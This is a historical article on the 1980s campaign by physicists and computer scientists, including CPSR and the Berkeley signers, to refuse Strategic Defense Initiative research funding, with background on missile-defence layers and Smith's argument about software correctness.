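# The Computer Scientists' Boycott of Strategic Defense Initiative Research Funding in the 1980s

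## The Star Wars programme and its offer to universities, 1983–1985

In 1985 and 1986 thousands of American academics pledged to refuse research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's programme to find a defence against nuclear missiles. Its opponents nicknamed it Star Wars. Physicists started and dominated the pledge, and computer scientists joined largely through a young membership organisation, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The computer scientist David Parnas gave the wider opposition its best-known technical argument in 1985, when he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel and said that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software.

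### What Reagan asked for

Reagan announced the idea of a missile defence on 23 March 1983, near the end of a televised speech. About 80 per cent of the speech's 4,500 words concerned the need to rearm against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). American security then rested on deterring a Soviet missile attack by threatening to destroy the Soviet Union in return. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, asked whether Americans could instead shoot the missiles down before they landed, and he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He admitted that the work might not be finished by the end of the century and that the threat of retaliation would have to stay in place meanwhile. He also conceded that a defence could look aggressive if the country that built it kept offensive weapons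 too. A country that can strike first and then stop a weakened reply has less to fear from starting a war.

Two study teams followed. The technical one, usually known as the Fletcher Study, concluded that new technologies justified a large research effort and recommended a pace that would let a president decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. In January 1984 the Pentagon launched SDI on that basis. Officials insisted from then on that SDI was only research. This mattered legally because the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space, in the air or at sea, but left room for research that stopped short of field-testing a prototype. Congress's technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) that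 the treaty ruled out building most types of advanced system.

The Fletcher team recommended $2,385 million for the programme's first year. The Defense Department asked Congress for $1,777 million and got $1,400 million, a cut it called "clearly detrimental" in the *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985, Reagan Library copy). *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, in Physics Today, puts the five-year plan at $26 billion. Losing a fifth of the request gave the programme's office good reason to care about its reputation in Congress, which partly explains the quarrel that broke out on campuses.

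### How a layered defence was meant to work

The planners hoped to attack long-range missiles in every phase of flight. The boost phase, while the engines burn, typically lasts three to five minutes, according to a glossary from the Office of Technology Assessment (1985). A Soviet missile that performed like the American MX would burn through its three stages in just under three minutes and reach about 200 kilometres, leaving a "bus" that releases ten warheads and any decoys. These coast through space for around twenty minutes in the midcourse phase. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall back through the atmosphere, which takes between 30 and 100 seconds.

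In midcourse there is plenty of time to intercept warheads, but sensors must distinguish them from light decoys, which follow the same path because there is no air to slow them. The atmosphere separates the two during re-entry, when almost no time remains. Planners therefore cared a great deal about the first few minutes of flight, the boost phase. *Strategic Defense*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured the programme, pointed out that a hit in this phase destroys all of a missile's warheads and decoys at once.

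Heritage also gave the main reason for having layers, which is that no single layer need be perfect. If each of three layers stops 80 per cent of what reaches it, only 0.8 per cent gets through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Of the roughly 8,500 Soviet warheads reported in Time's *Reagan for the Defense* in 1983, 68 would get through. Without the boost layer, the number rises to 340, before allowing for the extra decoys. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which they may not if they share tracking data or computers.

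During the boost phase, the system would have to detect the launches, work out the missiles' paths, assign a weapon to each missile, check which shots had hit and fire again at the survivors. It would then have to pass its list of surviving objects to the next layer while more missiles were still rising. People could perhaps authorise the defence to start, but they could not pick thousands of targets in three minutes. Computers would have to run the defence, using what the Pentagon called battle-management software.

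Battle management therefore became part of one of SDI's five research areas. The others covered sensors, beam weapons, weapons that destroy by collision, and a mixed group that included the system's ability to survive attack. By 1984 studies had begun to show that the defence would depend heavily on its software, according to a later master's thesis, *Framework for understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' software debates*. Physicists could assess the lasers and particle beams, but the software was a question for computer scientists, whom few people had consulted until then.

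### Cities or silos

Whether a missile defence was feasible depended on its purpose. If it was meant to protect the American population, stopping 90 per cent of 8,500 warheads would still let 850 through, enough to destroy the country's cities many times over. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, told Time that designing a system to intercept every missile was "infeasible", and that shooting down one missile was far easier than building a system that let none through.

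If the purpose were instead to protect missile silos, it would matter much less if some warheads got through, because the defence would succeed as long as enough American missiles survived to retaliate. Stopping half the attacking warheads might suffice, since Soviet planners could no longer count on a disarming first strike. Silos are also small, hardened targets, so interceptors could wait until the terminal phase. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, supporters of this option had in mind ground-launched interceptors, probably with nuclear warheads. But a silo defence would reinforce deterrence, and Reagan had asked for an alternative to it.

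The official goal was somewhere between the two. In its 1985 report to Congress the Pentagon listed eliminating the threat from ballistic missiles among SDI's aims, but two pages later it said the United States sought "not to replace deterrence, but to enhance it." The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from the policy statements that protecting the population against a determined Soviet effort "does not appear to be a goal" of SDI. It found a longer scenario in which research would look for defences cheaper than the missiles needed to get through them, and the two superpowers would then negotiate to deploy defences while cutting their arsenals. Only at the end, with very few missiles left, would neither be able to destroy the other's society. Protecting the population therefore depended on Soviet cooperation as much as on technology. Press accounts were no clearer. *700 Scientists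 Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985), a wire story in the Los Angeles Times that May, described SDI as a shield for American nuclear weapons.

This made the programme hard to argue against. A critic could answer the president's speech by showing that no system could protect the cities, but an SDI official could then reply that the programme had never promised so much. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985), a group of Berkeley computer scientists, tried to rebut both positions. Their *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* declared a reliable defence of the population infeasible "in the foreseeable future" and argued that a more limited system would feed the arms race by encouraging more offensive weapons. Computer scientists had the professional standing to make the first claim, but on the second they had no more authority than anyone else who had read about arms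 control.

### The recruiting drive

General James Abrahamson headed the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme. Soon after SDIO was created in 1984, James Ionson, an astrophysicist from NASA, persuaded him that it needed a branch for hard problems that the rest of SDI would not take on, from basic research to early working models. Abrahamson put Ionson in charge of this branch, the Innovative Science and Technology office (IST), which offered contracts to universities and small firms. Congress had not asked for the office and gave it no line in the budget; SDIO funded it with 3 per cent of the whole SDI account. By 1988 this came to $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts, half of them in universities, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988).

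In March 1985 Ionson briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions and gave them a list of research he wanted. He later called the response "immediate and overwhelming." By October he was claiming 2,700 to 3,000 proposals, each involving at least three people, as he told the student journalist Jody Becker (1985) in *SDI director says Soviets have shield*. Ionson had an office to promote, and some of the proposals were probably only short "white papers" in which researchers declared an interest, but the demand was real. The government had already picked Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Southern California and two other universities in May to study reliable circuits for SDI's electronics in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).

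Many who took the money did not think of themselves as working on missile defence. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* (1988) that J.R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, saw SDI as a way to pay for growing semiconductor crystals. Ionson encouraged this view of the grants. He promised that SDI work on campuses would stay unclassified and argued that secrecy would defeat the purpose of seeking new ideas.

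All of IST's money came from the Pentagon's budget category 6.3, which covers advanced development, the stage at which hardware starts to take shape. Basic research is 6.1 and exploratory development is 6.2. Ionson told Becker that 6.3 was "just where there was a lot of money" and that his office would apply the openness rules of 6.1. He also said that research would become sensitive once it turned into an application, and that by then the academics would have lost interest and moved on to something new. He may have been right about most of them, but this was only a prediction, and one reader wrote to the student paper to complain that he had given no guarantee.

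University presidents did not turn the money away, but those of Caltech, MIT and Stanford were angry at Ionson's claim that their universities belonged to consortia carrying out major SDI projects. They replied that the consortia consisted of individual researchers on contract, or of semi-independent centres such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. MIT's president, Paul Gray, also cited remarks attributed to Ionson at the March meeting that academic participation would lend SDI "prestige" and move Congress to fund it more generously. Gray called this a manipulative attempt to gain "implicit institutional endorsement" and said, "This university will not be so used."

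MIT continued to accept SDI contracts. Its provost, Francis Low, said that academic freedom allowed professors to work on any suitable project that carried no limits on publication or access, and that accepting a grant did not mean the institute was taking a position. According to Physics Today, Cornell required researchers who applied to SDI to state in writing that the university did not permit classified work and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The University of Michigan's regents and president endorsed a resolution encouraging SDI research.

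Ionson always denied the political motive. He told Becker that he had only wanted to show Congress some good ideas, and that it was "by no means meant to garner political support for SDI." In 1988, as he was leaving office, he told Charles that the charge was "absolute garbage". The March remarks are known only second-hand, through Gray, so their exact wording remains in doubt. But three presidents publicly disputed the claim about the consortia, and that claim bears out Gray's complaint whatever Ionson intended.

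### Computer science and the Pentagon

The military had funded university research for decades before SDI. The Office of Naval Research began contracting with universities for basic research in 1946, and the Army and the Air Force soon followed. The agency now known as DARPA was created in 1958, after Sputnik. The National Science Foundation was the civilian alternative. Robert Krinsky traced the later history in *Science and the Military*, an issue of Science for the People, a magazine that had campaigned against military research since the Vietnam War. In 1970 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited Pentagon research to projects with a specific military function, and by 1975 the department's spending at universities was 48 per cent below its 1969 level in real terms. It recovered under President Carter and kept rising under Reagan. Universities received 39.8 per cent of the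 Pentagon's basic-research money in 1980 and 54 per cent in 1986. SDI's payments to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars.

Krinsky's totals cover every field, and computer science depended on the Pentagon more than most. DARPA had paid for much of its founding work, including time-sharing (which let many people use one computer at once), the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) and the leading artificial intelligence laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. A computer scientist who refused defence money in 1985 was giving up the field's main source of funding. Universities competed hard for defence grants. In one 1986 round, 175 universities submitted proposals worth more than $6 billion and researchers at 70 institutions won 86 awards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Department of Defense Program*. "That's where the money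 is these days," said Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics who talked to reporters about a petition against SDI, in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985).

The Navy's grants had mostly not caused the trouble that SDI did, because the older agencies spread their money over many subjects, and a mathematician with a Navy contract was not taking sides on any particular weapon. SDI had a single, contested purpose, its budget came before Congress every year, and the president had staked his reputation on it. A letter in MIT's student newspaper compared the universities to the aircraft industry, whose thousands of employees had helped to swing votes in Congress for weapons contracts, and argued that SDI was recruiting professors to do the same. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that, whatever disclaimers a university attached, each application for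 funding would convey to Congress an implicit scientific endorsement of the programme.

Mermin's argument is weak if it treats every application for funding as an endorsement, because physicists would then have endorsed every policy of every agency that ever paid them. It is stronger when the funder uses the number of applicants to promote its programme, and Ionson spent 1985 announcing how many applicants he had.

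Computer scientists had less reason than physicists to treat SDI as a special case. DARPA had long funded their field, and in 1983, the year of Reagan's speech, it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a separate programme to develop artificial intelligence and advanced computing for military use. These plans included machines that would make decisions in battle. Roland (2002) later wrote the programme's history, *Strategic Computing*, under a Pentagon contract.

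## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, 1981–1985

CPSR brought many computer scientists into the dispute over SDI. It grew out of a discussion group that started in October 1981 on the message system of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), according to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, records* (2025). Reagan's speech on missile defence came seventeen months later. The people who joined were worried about nuclear war and about the part computers might play in starting one.

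### From a message to an organisation

Severo Ornstein was an engineer who worked early in his career on SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence system. He later led the design of special hardware for the ARPANET's first switching computers at BBN, a Massachusetts firm. In a Computer History Museum oral history (2016), he said he left BBN because the work was "getting more and more military". In 1976 he moved to PARC, where researchers could avoid the pressure to apply for DARPA money. After Reagan's election, as both superpowers made military threats, he wrote to colleagues across the laboratory, "I don't know about you, but I'm worried about this." He recalled that this took some nerve, because his colleagues never talked politics at work.

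*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces how CPSR formed, using its archives and interviews with seven of its leading members. The PARC group began to meet regularly with Stanford researchers, people from the computer industry and local activists to discuss what computer professionals could do for nuclear disarmament. They chose a name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983 they registered as a non-profit organisation, opened an office and started a newsletter.

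Brian Cantwell Smith, of PARC and Stanford's philosophy department, was CPSR's first president. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, had belonged to Computer People for Peace, an anti-war group of the Vietnam years. Laura Gould, Ornstein's partner, had also worked at PARC. She and Ornstein planned to move to Europe after leaving the laboratory, but stayed because they could find nobody else to keep CPSR going. In 1985 CPSR got its first executive director, Gary Chapman, a former medic with the Army Special Forces. Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* gives CPSR's original purpose as opposing the Strategic Computing Initiative, but that programme began two years after the mailing list.

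CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which dated from the 1960s and opposed nuclear war. Finn and DuPont found that it copied the physicians' structure of local chapters, which chose their own projects while the national agenda was set in Palo Alto. Ornstein later thought this was a mistake, because computer people were spread unevenly across the country and small chapters would not hold together. CPSR also copied the physicians' way of arguing. Doctors opposed nuclear war as doctors, by explaining what it would do to patients and hospitals, and CPSR's members hoped to use their knowledge of computers in the same way.

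### Wrong, or unworkable?

The analogy with medicine was looser than it seemed. A physician who describes mass burns has made most of the moral case, because nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. But a computer scientist who shows that a weapon will malfunction may have shown only that it needs more work.

In August 1982 several CPSR members discussed what made the physicians effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Suchman, who often led these conversations, asked whether CPSR should object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially those that explained what computers cannot do.

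The early public statements mixed moral objections to weapons with technical concerns about computers. In the general statement that Smith circulated in 1982, after much debate at meetings, members said they "deplore the extent to which our knowledge and skills are used to develop weapons". An advertisement for the San Jose Mercury News made the narrower claim that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war". By the first newsletter, in 1983, Suchman and Larson had decided that members would discuss the morality of the weapons at local meetings and comment in public on the role that computers played in them.

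The technical line won in public partly because CPSR did not ask its members to share a political ideology, and people who disagreed about deterrence could still agree that a program was unreliable. David Parnas, whose essays against the SDI software CPSR circulated from 1985, did not share all of its objections to nuclear weapons work. CPSR's legal status also favoured this approach, since its guidelines made education its main work and barred it, as a non-profit, from lobbying for specific legislation.

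The profession as a whole had little interest in the moral argument against military work. Since the Vietnam War, some engineers had pressed bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main learned society, to speak out against military uses of computers and Pentagon-funded research. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a 1984 public statement in which computer scientists rejected those calls and took a narrower view of their responsibility for harm. Like CPSR, the statement focused on the reliability of computer systems, but its writers wanted to strengthen the public confidence that CPSR was trying to weaken.

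### The dispute over Strategic Computing

CPSR's leaders used the technical argument against the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's 1983 plan for the initiative named three initial military applications: a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group. Newman (1984) passed on a trade-press report that funding would rise from $50 million to $95 million in the 1985 fiscal year in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, a message sent from a Xerox address to an online AI discussion group.

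Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. According to Finn and DuPont, the three argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They called this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. The magazine Computers and People also published their assessment of the plan in 1985.

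This argument concerned how the military should use AI and left open whether DARPA should fund the research, so a computer scientist could accept all of it and still apply for a grant. The argument applied more strongly to the carrier system, which might advise an admiral on whether to shoot, than to the vehicle, which might only run off the road.

The programme had broad support in the field, including at PARC, where Mark Stefik was among those who argued for it in 1985. Supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations. They also had some reason not to take the three weapons applications too seriously, because DARPA's managers had included them partly to satisfy the generals and justify the programme to Congress.

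Supporters of the programme liked the prospect that its money would shape the field for decades. CPSR's leaders feared this because they did not want generals to influence the field's direction. Jon Jacky, who wrote about military computing for the CPSR newsletter and elsewhere, was harsher. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, he accuses the programme's academic defenders of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". Jacky was a partisan, but he was describing a real change at DARPA, which had long paid for general research and was now asking for specific weapons. Its managers may well have seen these applications as a way to sell the research, but they were hard to abandon once Congress had funded them.

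John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed an organisation with the same name but a different aim, which was to promote the benefits of computers. He described it in *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (McCarthy, 1984), a note kept in his computer files. His first suggestion was to use databases to expose bogus medical and legal degrees. CPSR, based a few miles from his office, had already been using the name for two years.

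### Smith on the limits of correctness

The Bulletin article asserted a fundamental limit on reliability. Smith (1985) gave the reasons for it in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper he prepared for a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Budapest that summer. The paper began with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large force of Soviet missiles was on its way. The officials who conferred about it were sceptical because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

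Computer scientists had by then spent years and many millions of Pentagon dollars on program verification, a set of methods for proving mathematically that a program is correct. Smith argued that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm at Thule.

Smith argued that the designer of a computer system starts from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the system will deal with. Some traffic lights, for instance, rely on a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so cyclists get stuck at them. The designer then writes a specification, which states in the model's terms what the system should achieve, and a program, which gives the steps for achieving it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification, but it cannot show that the model fits the world, because the program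 and the specification both depend on the model. Smith wanted his colleagues to call this property "relative consistency", and he thought that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

He gave the example of a program specified to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 and C itself. If the programmer adds that condition, the next version may return −1 and −14. The programmer discovers the mistake here on the first trial, whereas the mistake at Thule was discovered when the moon rose.

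Ornstein told the Computer History Museum that he had met a harmless case of the same problem at BBN. A computer there tested the telephone lines to remote terminals by dialling every number in a table. Engineers who listened in on an apparently faulty terminal heard a man pick up, hear the beep and say, "Oh, it's you again, is it?" The program worked as its designers intended, but the table included somebody's private number.

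Other kinds of computer failure are also on record. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a later response to Smith, pointed to a long compendium of failures, many with mundane causes such as human carelessness. Smith listed other problems himself. An operator had once mounted a training tape, which simulated a Soviet attack, on a machine that then went into live service. Smith also noted that verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, while the Fletcher Study's panel on battle management expected SDI to need at least ten million. Better tools might narrow that gap, so he devoted most of his paper to the gap between models and the real world.

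Smith accepted that every program depends on a model and that people still board aircraft that computers help to land. He said that people trust such programs because they have worked in their real setting for a long time, with room to fail and be repaired, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. A missile defence would never, "God willing", go through that kind of trial. Simulation could not make up for this, because its builders also work from a model and would leave out anything they had overlooked, such as the moon.

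So his case against SDI depends more on the lack of a trial than on the limits of proof. Ornstein's experience with the ARPANET illustrates this. He would have bet his entire fortune that the first machine would work when it reached California, because his team had tested it exhaustively, even through the telephone company's own modems, and it did work. When the network grew beyond a single site, the team found traffic-flow problems that it had not properly anticipated, and fixed them. The engineers of a missile defence would probably encounter similar problems during a war.

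Smith did not think that people would do better than machines under the same conditions. Human reasoning also relies on partial models, he argued, so a person with a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should frighten us about as much as a computer would. He suggested looking for ways to slow weapons systems down through treaties. At Thule, someone had had time to remember where Khrushchev was. A defence that attacked missiles in the boost phase, as SDI's planners intended, would leave no time for that, though a mistaken shot from a defensive weapon would do less harm than a mistaken retaliation.

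### What members risked

CPSR and its members faced some consequences for opposing military computing. The organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and Gould wrote in 1983 that some members had lost opportunities because of the reach of military money through the field. Engineers with defence contracts had more to lose. Those in the Technology and Society Committee, another activist group in Silicon Valley, risked their security clearances.

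CPSR's founders were better protected than the union organisers whom Silicon Valley's chip manufacturers were firing. Many of the chip workers were immigrant women exposed to toxic chemicals. Most CPSR members were researchers and programmers with secure jobs and skills that employers wanted. Early members told Finn and DuPont that PARC's managers did not support their activism but never threatened them over it. Finn and DuPont think it also helped that CPSR presented its activism as a moral choice and kept away from labour organising. Ornstein left PARC in 1983 or 1984 and never took paid work again, so he had no employer to worry about.

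### Whether CPSR ran a boycott

CPSR does not appear to have run or endorsed a funding boycott as an organisation. It supplied speakers, analysis and a place for opponents of SDI to meet. Finn and DuPont, who studied its papers at Stanford and the University of Minnesota, describe no pledge to refuse money and no call for members to sign one. They do report that early members wanted the government to restrict military funding of SDI, whereas the campus pledge committed researchers to refuse the money themselves.

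CPSR worked as a teaching organisation. Members studied military planning documents, published reports, gave talks and took a slide show about computers and war around the country. The newsletter advertised copies of Parnas's papers for sale, and a speakers' bureau trained members to explain why nobody could write trustworthy code for a system as complex as SDI. Chapters had considerable freedom, so a local one may have backed the pledge without appearing in the national history. There was also some interest in personal refusal. The folder titles in Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) include "Why I won't work on SDI" and "Morality of defense work". A Boston group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, came closer to organising refusal by finding people jobs outside the defence industry.

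CPSR may have held back from a pledge to refuse SDI grants partly because its founders were researchers at PARC, who had no SDI money to turn down. The argument they had chosen, that a missile defence would fail, also mattered, because someone could accept it and still take SDI money for unrelated research. CPSR's legal status does not explain its restraint, since a pledge to refuse grants is not lobbying for a law.

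## The campus pledges to refuse the money, 1985–1987

The pledge to refuse SDI money began in two physics departments in the late spring of 1985. At Cornell, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund started a campaign against SDI grants in May, two months after Ionson briefed the universities. In mid-June they began taking a petition round the faculty, as Physics Today reported in July. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started their own petition that summer. Ann Krumboltz of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was running a separate campaign against SDI, told Science for the People that the boycott was "totally spontaneous" and that no arms-control group had sponsored it. She is probably right about how it started, since her organisation could easily have claimed some of the credit, but a national network of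 campus anti-nuclear groups helped to coordinate the pledge once it spread.

### Two petitions become one

The two pairs of organisers argued differently. Gronlund and Wright wrote that SDI and its "political acceptance" depended on individual scientists and engineers, who could therefore help to stop it by not taking part. Kogut and Weissman wrote mostly about weapons, arguing that no defence could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet first strike, that a more limited defence would speed up the arms race, and that the programme was a step towards the kind of weapons most likely to start a nuclear war.

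The campaigns had merged by October 1985, when The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, endorsed the pledge and quoted from the joint text. Thomsen's teaching case on research ethics, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018), reprints the full text, which opens with a slightly reworded version of the Illinois argument. The drafters then added a paragraph warning that SDI money was more likely than other funding to restrict academic freedom. They argued that researchers doing unclassified work would join consortia with others doing classified work, that officials openly conceded a successful project might become classified, and that export-control law might apply.

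The drafters then took up the Cornell argument and tied it to Congress. They wrote that SDI officials wanted prestigious institutions in the programme to help win votes, so researchers who opposed SDI but took part in it would be contributing to its political acceptance. At the end, the signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them.

The drafters also dropped the phrase "in the foreseeable future", which Kogut and Weissman had used when they called a reliable defence of the population infeasible. The unqualified claim could mean that nobody could build such a defence in 1985, which SDI's own managers admitted, or that nobody ever would, which no physicist could show. People could sign with either meaning in mind.

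### What the signers gave up

Signers promised to refuse only SDI funds, so they could still take money from the Navy, the Air Force or DARPA. This narrow scope mattered a great deal in computer science, where DARPA paid for so much of the research. A computer scientist who signed could keep working on the Strategic Computing Initiative's battle-management system for aircraft carriers without breaking the pledge. The pledge had no end date and no way to check whether signers kept it.

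Some scientists thought this distinction was too fine. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, had worked for twenty years on optical computing, which uses light to do calculations. The Air Force had supported his research and SDIO had not. He told Science for the People that he could have accepted Air Force money while refusing Star Wars money, but "I chose not to." The pledge would have required him only to refuse SDIO money, but he gave up optical computing and turned to medical imaging.

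Some signers gave up much more than others. Of the 6,500 people who had signed by May 1986, 2,800 (43 per cent) were graduate students. *Interface with the Public*, an ethics discussion from the American Physical Society, describes a hypothetical new student whose adviser already has a National Science Foundation grant. The student would have no reason to apply for money for several years, and the society asks whether forswearing SDI funds would then be misleading. It also notes that anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. The pledge was a public statement about a weapons programme, and the refusal was meant to make people take it seriously.

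Ionson made a similar point less sympathetically, telling reporters that the "vast majority" of signers worked in disciplines that were "not germane" to SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. His claim had some merit, since signers in fields such as astronomy were probably turning down very little funding. In November 1985, Physics Today reported that the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. He expected most of the takers to come from microwave and device physics and from particle-beam physics.

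But Ionson must have thought academic physicists had something to offer, since he had spent the previous year recruiting them. Some signers expected to lose by refusing the money. The Princeton mathematical physicist Elliott Lieb told The Press that doing so would probably hurt individual researchers, and his colleagues said that other research funds were getting tight. The Harvard Crimson's editors thought that many of the most prominent signers could have used SDI money for their own pet problems.

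### How many signed

The pledge spread quickly in physics. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, and about 200 people across the campus had signed in all, according to Physics Today. At Princeton in October, the signers included 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of the 42 faculty in mathematics. Only a third of Harvard's physicists had signed by then. The Crimson reported that the pledge was circulating on more than 40 campuses and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. At Dartmouth, 65 per cent of the physics and chemistry professors signed, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Star Wars*, although the college employed Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's best-known scientific advocates.

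The organisers announced national totals in Washington on 13 May 1986. They had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, and Wright said that majorities had signed in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Carlo Rubbia and Steven Weinberg. Kogut told the Los Angeles Times that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed, using a ranking from the Chronicle of Higher Education. The organisers compiled all these figures and decided which physics departments counted as research departments.

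Kogut later gave a total of nearly 7,000 signers, including more than 3,800 senior faculty, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. By January 1988 Science for the People was reporting more than 7,000 American signers. The organisers had therefore collected about 6,500 signatures in the first year and only a few hundred more in the next twenty months. Weissman said that people "tend to get burned out" and that replacements were then hard to find. Wright thought that most scientists went back to their research once the issue felt less urgent. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist who had circulated the pledge in her department, saw little point in pushing it further, since few new people were arriving and she did not want to harass colleagues who had already declined.

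Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an aide to SDI's director, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed. This was surely true of the country's engineers as a whole, most of whom worked in industry, where hardly anyone had asked them to sign. The organisers had focused on university science from the start.

Science for the People reported over 12,000 signers worldwide, including more than 3,000 in Japan, 1,300 in Canada and 750 in England. These three countries and the United States account for nearly all of the total. More than 500 British scientists, 22 of them Fellows of the Royal Society, had pledged to refuse SDI money by the time The Scientist published *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*. At the same time, a British union of scientific and technical staff was campaigning to keep SDI contracts out of the country's laboratories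 because it did not want jobs to move from domestic research into defence.

The Canadian figure is harder to interpret. In 1985 about 750 science and engineering faculty signed a national petition in Canada, 450 people signed one at the University of Toronto, and 650 signed one at McMaster University. Physics Today described all of these as petitions against space weapons and mentioned no promise about funding. Some of the 12,000 may therefore have opposed SDI without pledging to refuse its money.

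### Computer scientists among the signers

The organisers' published totals do not count computer scientists separately. The drafters sought their signatures, circulating the joint text in computer science and engineering departments as well as in the physical sciences. Kogut listed computer science among the fields represented in more than 110 departments. Science for the People reported that at least half the faculty had signed in 112 departments at 71 universities and colleges. Few campuses have two physics departments, so about 40 of the 112 were probably in other fields. Those 40 would have been spread across chemistry, mathematics, the branches of engineering and computer science, and only a handful may have been computer science departments.

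The clearest record from a computer science department comes from Berkeley. Late in 1985, Clark Thompson, then an assistant professor, asked his colleagues to sign a statement committing them not to "apply for or accept support" from SDIO. Eight people signed it: Thompson, Eugene Lawler, Manuel Blum, Richard Karp, Denis Baggi, Domenico Ferrari, Arthur Gill and Pat Grosh. Karp and Blum were leading figures in computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. The statement was almost word for word the original Illinois petition, so the older version was still circulating after the campaigns had merged.

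The government had chosen Berkeley that May to study circuits for SDI, so money was available there. But Lawler, Blum and Karp were theorists, and could probably do without it more easily than colleagues who built machines. Thompson, an assistant professor, took a different kind of risk, because assistant professors do not usually have tenure.

Eight signatures were few compared with the 53 from physicists at Illinois. Computer scientists had less to debate among themselves about the physics of lasers, and they depended more on the Pentagon, which may have made some of them reluctant to sign even a narrow pledge. They contributed mostly arguments to the protest. Physicists told reporters that the shield would not work, and by the autumn of 1985 many of them could cite Parnas's criticism of the software as one reason.

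### The letter from the laboratories

Scientists in industry and government laboratories organised a separate protest that did not involve refusing money. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) began circulating an open letter to Congress on 12 March 1986. Two of its fourteen sponsors were computer scientists. John Backus of IBM had invented the programming language FORTRAN, and Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories (no relation to the Berkeley petition) had co-written the Unix operating system.

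The sponsors objected that the administration had given the false impression of "virtually unanimous support" for SDI among scientists. They agreed with the campus organisers that nobody could make nuclear weapons obsolete in the foreseeable future and that a partial defence would escalate the arms race. They also asked whether a country facing strong economic competition could spare the scientists and engineers. They wanted Congress to limit SDI to the scale of exploratory research, not end it, and to compare it with other ways of making the country safer. Pierre Hohenberg, a Bell Labs physicist among the sponsors, told Physics Today that the aim was to "hold SDI to what the Administration says it is—a research program."

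The sponsors left a pledge out of the letter because laboratory employees usually had little say over where their funding came from. A professor who refused an SDI grant could look for another one and still had a salary, but an engineer whose employer took an SDI contract might have to resign to keep the same promise. The sponsors also promised not to make claims about the signers' views beyond the text of the letter, which was useful to people whose employers did defence work.

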